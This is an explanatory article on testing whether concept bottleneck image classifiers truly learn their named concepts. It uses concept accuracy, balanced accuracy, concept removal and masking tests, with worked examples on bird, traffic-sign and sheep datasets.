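# Concept removal and pointing-game tests: checking whether a concept model has learned a concept

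## Concept models and the question of what they have learned

A concept model is an image classifier that predicts named, human-understandable properties of an image, called concepts, and uses them to explain or make its decision. Examples of concepts are "black bill" and "octagonal shape". A model can predict a concept correctly from something else that tends to appear with it, and two tests check for this failure. In concept removal, a tester removes the concept from the image and checks whether the model stops predicting it. In the pointing game, the tester computes a heatmap, which scores each image location by its estimated contribution to the prediction, and checks whether the highest-scoring location falls on the concept. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) proposed using the two tests together for concept models in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, to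 supplement the usual comparison of predictions with labels.

Most of the research concerns the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the class from those concepts. Researchers had tried the idea on faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predicted the class directly from pixels were soon more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and closed most of the accuracy gap.

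### From photograph to species

One of the models that Koh and colleagues built identifies 200 species of bird by way of 112 concepts, which cover features like wing colour and the shape of the beak. A single photograph, say of a crow on a fence post, is enough to follow how it works. (The scores here are invented for illustration.)

A large image network computes 112 raw scores from the pixels, one per concept. A raw score can be any number, and a higher one means stronger evidence for the concept. Suppose the crow gets 3 for "black bill" and −4 for "yellow belly". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a raw score s, converts these to values between 0 and 1, about 0.95 for the black bill and 0.02 for the yellow belly. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the black bill counts as present and the yellow belly as absent. A second, much smaller network then predicts the species from the concepts.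 In the bird model, this network is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept's score by a weight and adds up the products, and the model predicts the species with the largest total. The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because the image can affect the species prediction only through them.

The threshold matters more to the human reader than to the model's computation, because many CBMs pass the graded scores to the second network. Only "hard" CBMs pass on a yes or no.

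Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. Independent training fits each network separately, using the true concept labels as inputs to the second. Sequential training fits the image network first and then trains the second network on its outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus the concept error weighted by a number λ.

Under joint training, a concept score can encode information beyond the concept it is named for. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained joint models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, each through a bottleneck of a single concept. A predictor given only the true value of that concept had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80 on the severity grade, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, which was possible only if the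 single score held information about severity beyond the concept itself. Researchers call this leakage. It differs from deriving a concept from the wrong part of the image, though a model can have both faults.

### What people want from the concept layer

The concept layer is supposed to explain the model's predictions to people and let them correct its concepts. A birder who asks why the model predicted "crow" can look at the predicted concepts and the weights that tie them to the species. If she sees that a concept is wrong, she can overwrite it and rerun the second network. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays, where supplying the true values of two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

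Suppose the image network gives "black bill" a high score because the bird's head is black. The answer is right for the crow but would be wrong for a male Eurasian blackbird, which has a black head and an orange bill. Even for the crow, the explanation is faulty, since it cites a bill that played no part in the decision. The problem is worse if the network recognises the species from the bird's overall look and scores "black bill" high because crows have black bills. The explanation is then circular, because the model uses the black bill to identify a crow it has already recognised. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a model that predicts the concept "red fruit" from the fruit bowl, so the redness of the fruit can't explain the model's decision.

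Correcting concepts by hand has a related problem. Suppose the birder changes "black bill" to absent for the blackbird. If training was joint or sequential, the second network fitted its weights to a score that in practice tracked head colour, so replacing that score with a fact about the bill can push the decision the wrong way. Independent training avoids this, because the second network learned from true bill colours. But if the other 111 scores come from the same mistaken guess at the species, the birder has corrected only one of the errors. Koh and colleagues observed a failure of this general kind in a joint model for the knee X-rays, trained with a very small λ so that concept errors hardly counted. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the final error slightly larger.

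Correcting a model's concept values can improve its predictions on average even when the model derives those concepts from the wrong part of the image. Koh and colleagues' bird models improved substantially once they were given the true values for several groups of concepts. But in Margeloiu and colleagues' heatmaps for CBMs on the same birds, the "wing pattern" maps covered the entire bird and the "leg color" maps missed the leg. Improvement after correction is therefore weak evidence about what the image network was using beforehand.

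### Labels that say what but not where

The training data allow these substitutions. Most concept models learn from image-level labels, which mark each concept as present or absent in an image but don't give its location. Such labels are much cheaper to collect than outlines, but training on them reinforces any feature that correlates with the right answer. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from a set of synthetic playing-card images. The two, three and four of hearts always appear together in these images, so their labels are identical and a network cannot work out from them which name belongs to which card.

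The bird labels have a subtler problem, which is that the species alone determines them. A single crowdworker without birding expertise supplied each annotation, and workers disagreed about such things as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the concepts present in at least ten species, which reduced 312 concepts to 112. The vote removes a good deal of noise, but it also means that a network that recognised all 200 species could reproduce every label without ever using a bill.

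Labels of this sort are *class-level*. Furby and colleagues point out that they are false for some photographs, because the picture may crop out the body part or the bird may look different because of its sex or age. *Instance-level* labels, such as the radiologists' readings of the knee X-rays, describe the individual image, so two images of the same class can have different concepts.

To check where a model's evidence lies, a tester needs the concept region, the part of the image that shows the concept. It may be a mask (the exact set of pixels), a box (a rectangle around them) or a point (one location, such as the tip of a bird's bill). A mask takes the most work to draw. A box includes some background, and with a point the tester has to decide how close the evidence must be to count as a hit.

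For some concepts, the relevant region is the whole image, and Raman and colleagues note that no location can be wrong for these. One of the bird concepts is "medium size (9–16 in)", which a photograph without a scale hardly shows. Other concepts have tiny regions. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares concept models on photographs with annotated parts, where a beak covers 0.71% of the image on average and a left eyebrow 0.09%, compared with 16% for a torso.

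### Kinds of concept model and the images used to test them

Concept models differ mainly in where their concepts come from. *Supervised* models, like those of Koh and colleagues, learn their concepts from labels that people attached to the training images.

A *post-hoc* model starts from a network already trained for another purpose. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) collect images with and without a concept and fit a linear boundary between the network's internal representations of the two groups. These images may come from a different dataset. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and an image scores high if its representation points that way. When they lack labelled images, they get the direction from the concept's name alone, using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space.

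*Label-free* models use no human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3 list concepts for each class, then trained the concept layer to follow CLIP's scores for how well each image matches each concept. One of their three prompts asked for the things most commonly seen around an object, so some of the concepts are, by design, things that tend to appear with the object. The automatic labels can also be wrong. Furby and colleagues cite a pipeline that attached "long tail with white stripes" to a bird whose tail was not visible. If a label-free model matches its training scores, that shows only that it agrees with CLIP, and a tester who wants to know more needs labels or regions from another source.

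Five collections of images recur in the experiments:

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with an outline of each bird and a point for each visible body part, but no mask of the bill.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, to which Heidemann and colleagues assigned 43 concepts such as colours, shapes and numbers.
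- The generated 3D shapes are computer-drawn scenes, also from Heidemann and colleagues, with two to four objects each from a stock of six shapes; the software can draw a scene again with one shape left out.
- COCO consists of everyday scenes with various objects in them, and some objects tend to bring others along: an image with a wine glass often has a dining table in it too.
- Pascal-Part adds masks of object parts, such as beaks and wheels, to ordinary photographs; Alshami and colleagues used 4,737 of its images, with 89 part concepts.

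### Three claims in one phrase

The statement "the model has learned the concept 'black bill'" can mean that the model predicts a black bill for the birds that have one and for no others. Concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that match the labels on a test set, measures this. The statement can also mean that the prediction depends on the concept's visual evidence, so that the model would stop predicting a black bill if somebody painted the bill out. Concept removal accuracy measures this dependence. A third possible meaning is that the bill's own pixels contribute most to the score, which pointing-game accuracy measures.

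A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A model that infers bill colour from the species is right about every ordinary crow without depending on the bill. Another might use both the bill and the head, either of which is enough for its prediction. Its heatmap may well peak on the bill, but it will still predict a black bill after the bill is removed. A model can also pass both of the newer tests without having learned colour. If long bills in the training images are mostly black, a network may respond to length. Its evidence is then on the bill, and its answer changes when the bill is removed. To detect this, a tester would need images in which the bill's colour changes but its length stays the same.

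Margeloiu and colleagues had judged their heatmaps by eye, but Heidemann and colleagues wanted a quantitative test. They used concept removal alongside the pointing game, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues had used to score heatmaps for ordinary image classifiers. Their opening example is a bird photograph from which they had edited out the bill. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and it did so for two of those three concepts even when the whole head was missing. According to Alshami and colleagues, researchers still most often judge CBMs only by the accuracy of their concept and class predictions.

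## Judging a concept by its accuracy

Concept accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to compute, because it needs only predictions and labels. CUB already has labels for 112 concepts in each of its roughly 5,800 test photographs, which allows about 650,000 comparisons. Concept removal requires an edited copy of each image, while the pointing game requires concept regions and a heatmap method that may be unreliable. Accuracy also works for a concept like "medium size", which nobody can erase from a photograph or point to.

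Concept accuracy also measures what most users care about. A birder who reads "black bill" wants to know whether the bill is black. Comparing a model's concept scores with labels can also expose a meaningless concept layer that looks fine in other respects. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that grades pain in sheep from eight facial states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". The researchers trained a second version without labels for these states. It graded pain just as well (its chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was 0.528, against 0.524 for the first version), and its decisions still depended entirely on the eight named scores. But its concept accuracy was 0.109, compared with 0.801 for the first version. Only the comparison with the labels revealed that the names no longer matched the faces.

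Accuracy can also become a much harder test if the tester chooses the score, the labels and the images with care.

### When a concept is rare

Plain accuracy misleads when most images lack the concept. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a bird with a blue crown. A model that always answers "absent" is right about the other 980, so its accuracy is 98%. A second model finds 15 of the 20 blue crowns and wrongly reports a blue crown in 40 of the other photographs. It is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 95.5%.

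Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging how often the model predicts "present" when the concept is there and how often it predicts "absent" when it isn't. The first model scores 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The second scores 75% and 95.9%, which average to about 85%. *AnyBottle* (2026), which describes a method for choosing small sets of concepts, applies the same correction to class predictions by averaging recall (the share of true cases found) over all classes.

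Other measures depend only on how the model ranks the images, not on the threshold. To compute average precision for one concept, the tester sorts the images from the highest score to the lowest. At each image that has the concept, she calculates the share of images so far that have it, and then she averages these shares. If three images have the concept and rank first, second and sixth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean over all concepts. A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports both for its concept model. Neither measure shows whether the threshold is in the right place. With a threshold of 0.5, a model could score every bird with a blue crown above every other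 bird but still below 0.5, and so report no blue crowns.

The sheep data show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Most of the sheep have relaxed faces, with 87% of the ears flat, 86% of the eyes open, and 89% of the noses forming a shallow U. A predictor that always chose the most common state would be right 86.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the model. But the model recognised 52.5% of the rotated ears and 58.7% of the partly closed eyes, which are signs of pain that the constant predictor always misses. The model's average recall over the states with enough examples was 0.563, compared with 0.429 for the constant predictor.

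The counts for each state also show that the shortfall comes from noses, where the model was right only about 26% of the time. On ears and eyes together, it was right about 91% of the time, compared with about 86% for the constant predictor. The pooled figure therefore combines the results of a useful detector for ears and eyes with those of a nearly useless one for noses.

An average over many concepts can hide low-scoring ones in the same way, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also reports the average for the worst tenth of concepts. Scores can also be too close to tell the models apart. When Alshami and colleagues compared six supervised models on CUB, five had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96%.

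### Labels for the species and labels for the photograph

CUB has two sets of labels for the same 112 concepts. Koh and colleagues made the species-level labels by majority vote from the original annotations, which workers made for each photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the two sets agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose to about 84% when they kept only the annotations that workers had marked as definite. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, and in the rest it was the other way round.

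A model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The standard CBM in the audit scored 94.8%, so its predictions must match the species label in at least two-thirds of the cases where the workers' answer differs from it. This is easiest for a model that recognises the species. Some of these conflicts are the workers' mistakes, so a prediction that matches the species label may still be right about the bird. Even so, a score of 95% on these labels is not evidence that the model attends carefully to each photograph.

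When Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested the CBM on the labels for each photograph instead, its accuracy was 80.2%, but its AUROC was only 0.64. They also built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. It was less accurate, at 74.8%, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.70.

### Testing on images where two concepts separate

Better scores and labels still don't show whether a model uses one concept to predict another. Testing this requires images that show only one of the two concepts. Heidemann and colleagues therefore divided the test images for each pair of concepts into dependent samples, which show both concepts or neither, and independent samples, which show only one.

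"Yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" are one of the most strongly correlated pairs of concepts in CUB. A model that has learned only "yellow underparts" and gives "yellow belly" the same label is right about the belly on every dependent sample and wrong on every independent one, so its accuracy depends on how common the independent samples are. If each concept appears in a share p of the images, and their labels have a correlation of r, the two labels differ in 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of the images. For concepts that each appear in half the images, with a correlation of 0.9, that is 5%, so the copying model is 95% accurate. For concepts that each appear in a tenth of the images, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to make it 91% accurate.

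Negative correlations reverse the pattern. A model that predicts "medium size" whenever the bird is not "small" does well on the independent samples and badly on the dependent ones. If a model predicts each concept from evidence for that concept, its accuracy should be similar on both.

Heidemann and colleagues compared balanced accuracies so that an uneven mix of present and absent labels would not create a gap by itself. On CUB, the gap was widest for correlations near 1 and near −1. The evidence is much better for the positive correlations, because 119 of the 5,095 pairs they plotted had a correlation above 0.6 and only one had a correlation below −0.6. Nearly four-fifths of the pairs had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, where knowing one concept helps little in predicting the other.

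The method mostly failed on the traffic signs in GTSRB, where the researchers could test only 18 of the 903 pairs formed by the 43 concepts. Calculating balanced accuracy on both subsets requires images with both concepts, with neither, with only the first and with only the second. In GTSRB, every stop sign is octagonal and no other sign is, so no image shows one concept without the other. Round signs are never triangular, so no image shows both. Only two of the 18 pairs had a correlation above 0.6. The gap seemed larger for these, but the confidence intervals were wide.

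The split has some weaknesses that more images would not fix. A model that recognises the species and reports its usual concepts does equally well on dependent and independent samples, because the species determines the labels in both. The split can reveal that one concept is a proxy for another, but it can miss a proxy that is not on the list of concepts. A large gap may also have a cause other than a proxy, since birds with yellow underparts but no yellow belly may be hard to label.

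### A test set without correlations

A stronger remedy is to test on images in which the concepts occur independently of one another. If two concepts each appear in half of these images, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the set, and the copying model's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. Copying from a third concept, or from several at once, no longer works either. Heidemann and colleagues could generate such a test set for their 3D shapes, but they note that this is usually not available for real-world data.

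Part of the difficulty is that 112 concepts have 2^112 possible combinations, or about 5 × 10^33, and the 200 species in CUB supply at most 200 of them when every image of a species has the same concept labels. A tester can balance one pair of concepts by discarding images, but this leaves fewer images and may unbalance other pairs. Some combinations are also very rare or never occur. A bird's forehead and crown are next to each other, so a blue forehead rarely comes without a blue crown, and road authorities don't put speed limits on octagonal signs.

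Someone then has to make the missing images, as the SUB benchmark does by generating birds with one attribute swapped. Even a balanced set controls only for the listed concepts. If birds with blue crowns still tend to sit among leaves, a model that responds to leaves will score well on blue crowns.

### Whether using correlated evidence is a fault

These stricter tests assume that a model should predict a concept from the concept itself. This assumption is open to reasonable objection, because in some CUB photographs the tail is hidden but the label still gives its colour. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model then has to use something else, such as the colour of the chest. An experienced birder would do much the same, identifying the species from the visible parts and recalling its tail colour, and would usually be right.

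*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defends another kind of extra information, class information that leaks into concept scores. Concept lists in real applications are normally incomplete, so a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and to let people correct it. The paper also says that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive. On this view, as with the hidden tail, information that improves predictions may be useful even if the concept's name doesn't cover it. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, but they would still want to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

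Raman and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, reply that such a prediction may be accurate but no longer explains the model's decision, which is the objection behind their fruit-bowl example. They add that the prediction becomes less robust to changes elsewhere in the image.

Measuring accuracy can settle the point about robustness, because a test on enough white-chested birds with black tails will show whether the model fails on them. The point about explanation still applies even if the accuracy is perfect. Raman and colleagues prove that a predictor can achieve a low error on a concept using only other concepts that correlate with it strongly enough.

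A visible tail is a better test of the disagreement than a hidden one, because a photograph of a bird with a hidden tail contains no direct evidence of the tail's colour. The model then has to infer the colour, since a yes-or-no concept doesn't let it abstain, whereas CUB's annotators could mark a part as not visible. One model might use the chest only when the tail is hidden, while another always uses it. For a white-chested bird with a visible black tail, the second model would report a white tail, and the argument for using correlated evidence doesn't justify that answer.

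Saralajew and colleagues measured how much a wide view of the image helps. They trained models on the species-level labels and restricted each concept score to smaller and smaller patches. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8% for a standard network, which can use the whole image, to 90.4% with patches 33 pixels wide, 84.0% with 17 pixels and 76.2% with 9. Part of this loss is unrelated to proxies, since a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. But going from the whole image to 33 pixels also reduced how often a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores alone, from 72% to 43%. This suggests that the wide view adds a lot of information about the species to the concept scores as well as making them more accurate, although changing the network may have altered more than its field of view.

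A model can use a helpful feature under the wrong concept name, as the sheep model shows. One of its concepts is a nose in an "extended V", the most severe nose state on the pain scale, which occurs only once in the data. In a sample of twelve test images, the model predicted this state for six of the eleven noses. All six noses were relaxed, and the model predicted no pain for all six sheep, with the "extended V" counting in favour of that prediction each time. The model had apparently found some feature that is associated with pain-free sheep and helps predict pain levels. A vet reading the explanation would see a sign of severe pain given as evidence that the sheep was comfortable. Checking the concept against its labels exposes this error, but it would not if the feature also happened to match those labels.

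Inferring tail colour from the chest is acceptable for someone who only wants a list of tail colours, provided the new birds resemble the old ones, but it is a fault for someone who wants to check the model's reasons or correct its concepts.

### Whether accurate concepts are good in other ways

If accurate concepts were also good in every other respect, a tester could measure accuracy and skip the rest. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied how far this holds. They compared a standard CBM, trained on human labels, with four models that got their concept labels or scores from vision-language models, which process images and text together. The images were synthetic 3D scenes, celebrity faces (the CelebA dataset) and the CUB birds. They measured accuracy by AUROC, because plain accuracy is unsuitable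 for rare concepts, and used three further measures of concept quality:

- The leakage score compares two classifiers that predict the class, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the predicted ones. The researchers started with the concepts least related to the class and added the others one by one. The score is based on the average advantage of the predicted concepts.
- Disentanglement is high if each predicted concept helps to predict only one true concept, and low if it helps to predict many.
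- The oracle impurity score is high if the predicted concepts relate to the true concepts differently from the way the true concepts relate to one another.

The pattern is clear in the results for CelebA, where the models predicted a person's gender from 39 facial attributes. The last column is the class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | Source of concept labels or scores | Concept AUROC | Disentanglement (higher is better) | Impurity (lower is better) | Leakage (lower is better) | Class F1 |
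|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the paper's own figures, the abstract's claim that concept accuracy and concept quality are "not strongly correlated" holds only for leakage. Across 75 trained models, concept AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so more accurate concepts were usually also purer and less entangled. Leakage rose with the accuracy of the class predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB, and did not follow disentanglement or impurity.

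The strong correlations call for some caution. The 75 models are five runs each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and runs of the same combination barely differ, so there are far fewer than 75 independent data points. The models' concepts also range from very good to very bad, so a tester can learn little from the correlations about models that all score around 95%. Several of the AUROC values are well below 0.5, the value for a random order, so the AUROC values are safer to use for ranking the models than as absolute scores.

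Like accuracy, impurity depends only on the model's outputs and the true labels, so it doesn't show which pixels produced those outputs. Raman and colleagues computed impurity for models of different depths, trained on simple images of two shapes. The models differed widely in how much changes outside a concept's region could shift the prediction for that concept, but their impurity scores all lay between 0.05 and 0.10.

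## Judging a concept by removing it from the image

A model that detects black bills should stop predicting a black bill once the bill is removed from the image. A removal test checks this by comparing the model's predictions for a photograph and for a copy with the bill edited out. If the edit changes nothing but the bill, any change in the prediction is due to the bill. Accuracy can't isolate the bill's effect, even on carefully chosen images, because it compares predictions for different photographs, and two photographs of birds differ in much more than their bills.

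Editing also produces images that a tester could never collect. Crows have black bills, so ordinary crow photographs cannot distinguish a model that uses the bill from one that recognises crows, but a photograph with the bill edited out can. The tester also does not have to guess what the model uses instead of the bill. Comparing dependent and independent samples can miss a proxy that is not on the list of concepts. But if the model still predicts a black bill after the bill is removed, that prediction is suspect whether the model relies on the head, the species or the leaves behind the bird.

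Correcting a concept score by hand is no substitute for editing the image, because the image network has already finished its work by then.

### Counting the reports that disappear

Heidemann and colleagues define the measure in terms of true positives, which are images that have the concept and for which the model reports it:

concept removal accuracy = (true positives that change from "present" to "absent" after removal) / (all true positives)

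Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs show a black bill. The model predicts a black bill in 290 photographs and is right about 270 of them. It therefore has 20 false positives and misses 30 black bills, which gives it a plain accuracy of 95%. The tester then removes the bill from the 270 photographs and runs the model again. The prediction changes to "absent" for 189 of them, so the concept removal accuracy is 189/270, or 70%. For the other 81, the model still predicts a black bill, so its original correct prediction did not need the bill.

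The formula leaves out the other 730 photographs. These include the 20 false positives, which may be the best clues that the model uses a proxy. If most of them show birds with black heads and orange bills, the tester can guess what the model responds to, but these birds have no black bill to remove. The 730 also include the 680 photographs that the model correctly marks as "absent". To test those, somebody would have to add a black bill and check whether the model detects it.

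Leaving out the missed bills can make a poor detector look perfect. A model that found only 10 of the 300 black bills, and changed its prediction for all 10 after removal, would score 100%. Interpreting the score therefore also requires knowing the share of black bills that the model finds. A model that always predicts "present" scores 0%, as it should. If a model always predicts "absent", it has no true positives, so the score is undefined.

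The measure also depends on the threshold. If removal lowers a score from 0.98 to 0.55, the concept is still classified as present and the test counts a failure, whereas a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success. Rare concepts also produce small samples. The model in the earlier example that found 15 blue crowns would have only 15 true positives, so a single photograph would change its concept removal accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

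### Carrying out a removal

The tester selects the true positives and removes the concept from each image, which is nearly all of the difficulty. The tester then runs the model again with the same threshold and counts how many reports changed.

Heidemann and colleagues could redraw their 3D scenes without a given shape, so they were able to compute concept removal accuracy over a whole test set. This revealed a badly learned shape that ordinary test accuracy had not revealed. They note that photographs usually have to be edited by hand, one at a time, so they recommend removal from photographs mainly as a first, qualitative check. They used it that way on a few birds and traffic signs.

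Covering the concept region is much faster, and researchers have tested thousands of photographs this way. It needs a mask, a box or a point for each concept, and something to fill the gap. Researchers have used black, the average colour of the training images, a blur of the original pixels, and the average colour of the rest of the picture. *What is Missing?* (2026), a paper on neurons that respond when a concept is absent, points out that whatever fills the gap may introduce a new concept, and concludes that removal from an image can only be approximate.

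Removing a body part can also remove several concepts at once. Erasing a bill removes its length and shape along with its colour, so a change in the model's output doesn't show that the model relied on the colour.

### A bird without a bill

Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, but the model still reported the bill as "black", "shorter than the head" and "all-purpose" (a bill shape). Its concept removal accuracy on this photograph was therefore zero out of three.

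This result alone doesn't show where the evidence was, because a network that infers the bill from the feathers around it would also give high scores with the bill removed. The version without a head helps narrow this down. Two of the three concepts still had high scores in it, so the rest of the picture was enough for those two. The high score for "shorter than the head" is especially odd, since it compares a bill and a head that are both missing.

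This photograph shows that the bill was not necessary for the prediction, although a user who reads "black bill" as a reason for the species prediction would assume that it was. It doesn't prove that the model ignores bills, since the model may use both the bill and the body. One photograph also can't show how common the failure is.

The model's behaviour can reasonably be defended as a result of training on the CUB labels. Saralajew and colleagues note that these species-level labels mark typical concepts as present even when the pose or an obstacle hides the body part. A photograph of a crow with its bill erased resembles one in which the bill is hidden, whose training label would still be "black bill", so the model's prediction is correct by the standard of its training data.

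The defence is stronger for wing and tail concepts than for some others. According to Saralajew and colleagues, annotators were particularly often unable to see these concepts, so the network has to infer them in many training images. Whether the fault lies in the labels or the network matters to a developer, who may need better labels more than a better network, but the report of a black bill misleads a user either way.

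### Measuring how far the score falls

Graded versions of the test record how much the score changes, so a large drop counts even if it doesn't cross the threshold. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, used two such measures. If a concept's score is s before deletion and s′ afterwards, they are

ratio = s′ / s

difference = s − s′

A model that depends on the deleted region should have a low ratio and a large difference. The fall from 0.98 to 0.55 gives a ratio of 56% and a difference of 0.43, but does not change concept removal accuracy.

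The researchers drew boxes around the relevant parts in 300 CUB photographs and set every pixel inside the boxes to zero. They compared three models, none of which learns from human concept labels. The label-free CBM learns from CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from an object detector. The researchers trained the third, their own locality-aware model, to tie each concept to the image patches that match it.

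On average, deletion left 87% of the concept score in the label-free CBM, 90% in VLG-CBM and 79% in the locality-aware model. The score fell by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.18 respectively. These figures imply that the scores started at roughly 0.85 to 0.9 and ended at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The average score after deletion was still well above 0.5, so many of the reports would presumably have counted as failures under concept removal accuracy.

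The results on other images were similar. On photographs of animals from ImageNet, a large general collection, VLG-CBM kept 99% of its score and the locality-aware model kept 88%. Removing the concept had the largest effect on photographs of skin disease, where the locality-aware model kept 66%. This may be because a lesion leaves fewer clues elsewhere in the picture than a bird's wing does, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

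These figures are less exact than they look, for two reasons. GPT-4o labelled which concepts were present, with instructions to favour "present" in uncertain cases, so some of the deleted concepts may never have been in the image. The concepts it labelled were also those that contributed most to each model's decisions, so they may differ between models.

Measuring drops on a scale from 0 to 1 has a more general problem. The logistic function flattens near both ends, which hides changes in the scores of confident models. Suppose deletion lowers a raw score by 2. If it falls from 6 to 4, the converted score goes from 0.998 to 0.982, and the ratio is 98%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the converted score goes from 0.73 to 0.27, the ratio is 37%, and the report changes to "absent". The network lost the same amount of evidence in both cases. The tests in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* avoid this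 problem by using raw scores. They divide each drop by the standard deviation of that concept's raw scores over the test images to make drops comparable between concepts.

### Masking the right part and the wrong part

Raman and colleagues measured the effect of masking a concept's own region and compared it with the effect of masking another concept's region. Write g_j(x) for the model's score for concept j on image x, and x∖j for the same image with the region of concept j masked. With k concepts, the two scores for an image are

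relevant masking = (1/k) Σ_j |g_j(x∖j) − g_j(x)|

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σ_j average over j′ of |g_j(x∖j′) − g_j(x)|

In the second formula, j′ runs over the concepts whose regions don't overlap with concept j's region. For "black bill", the relevant mask covers the bill, and the irrelevant masks cover the belly, the tail and so on. If the score is 0.95 on the original photograph, 0.80 without the bill and 0.81 without the belly, the changes are 0.15 and 0.14, so the bill has hardly more influence than the belly. A model that uses the right region should have a high relevant score and an irrelevant score near zero.

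For CUB, they blacked out the pixels within 0.3 image widths of the body part's point. To protect neighbouring parts, they did not black out any pixel closer to another part's point. For COCO, they used the boxes that come with the data. Their COCO concepts were ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons.

The tests covered the standard CBM, the label-free CBM and two models with richer internal representations. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) also uses vectors, but models each as a normal distribution to represent uncertainty. The label-free CBM was suitable only for CUB, because it needs a description of each class.

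| Images | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

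On CUB, masking the part a concept describes had almost the same effect on that concept as masking another part, in all four models. For the standard CBM, masking the belly affected the belly concepts about as much as it affected the back and forehead concepts. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave the same pattern.

On COCO, the standard CBM responded about one and a half times as strongly to the relevant mask, probably because COCO's labels describe the individual image. A bowl out of sight doesn't count as present, so inferring it from the table helps a network less. COCO's concepts are also whole objects, which are easier to tell apart than neighbouring parts of one bird.

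Raman and colleagues suggest that CEM and ProbCBM may handle the problem better, citing ProbCBM's larger gap on COCO. That gap is larger only as a ratio. ProbCBM responded three times as strongly to the relevant mask as to the irrelevant ones, but the difference was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the standard CBM. Its scores hardly changed under any mask, even when the mask covered the object it was predicting. For CEM, the gap on COCO was smaller than the variation between training runs.

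Raman and colleagues describe the largest changes in score as a loss of accuracy of at most 15%, but a score can change without any loss of accuracy. If every score fell from 0.95 to 0.80, all the reports would stay the same, and so would the accuracy.

On CUB, even a perfect detector would score far below 1 on relevant masking, because the formula averages over all 112 concepts, including those the bird lacks. A crow has no yellow belly, so the score for "yellow belly" should be near 0 before and after the belly is masked. Raman and colleagues sort the 112 concepts into 28 groups, such as the possible colours of one part. If a bird has one concept from each group, a perfect detector would change 28 of its 112 scores from 1 to 0 under the relevant masks, for a relevant masking score of 0.25. The measured score of 0.113 is not so small compared with 0.25. The irrelevant masking score of 0.107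 is the worse result, because it should have been about 0.

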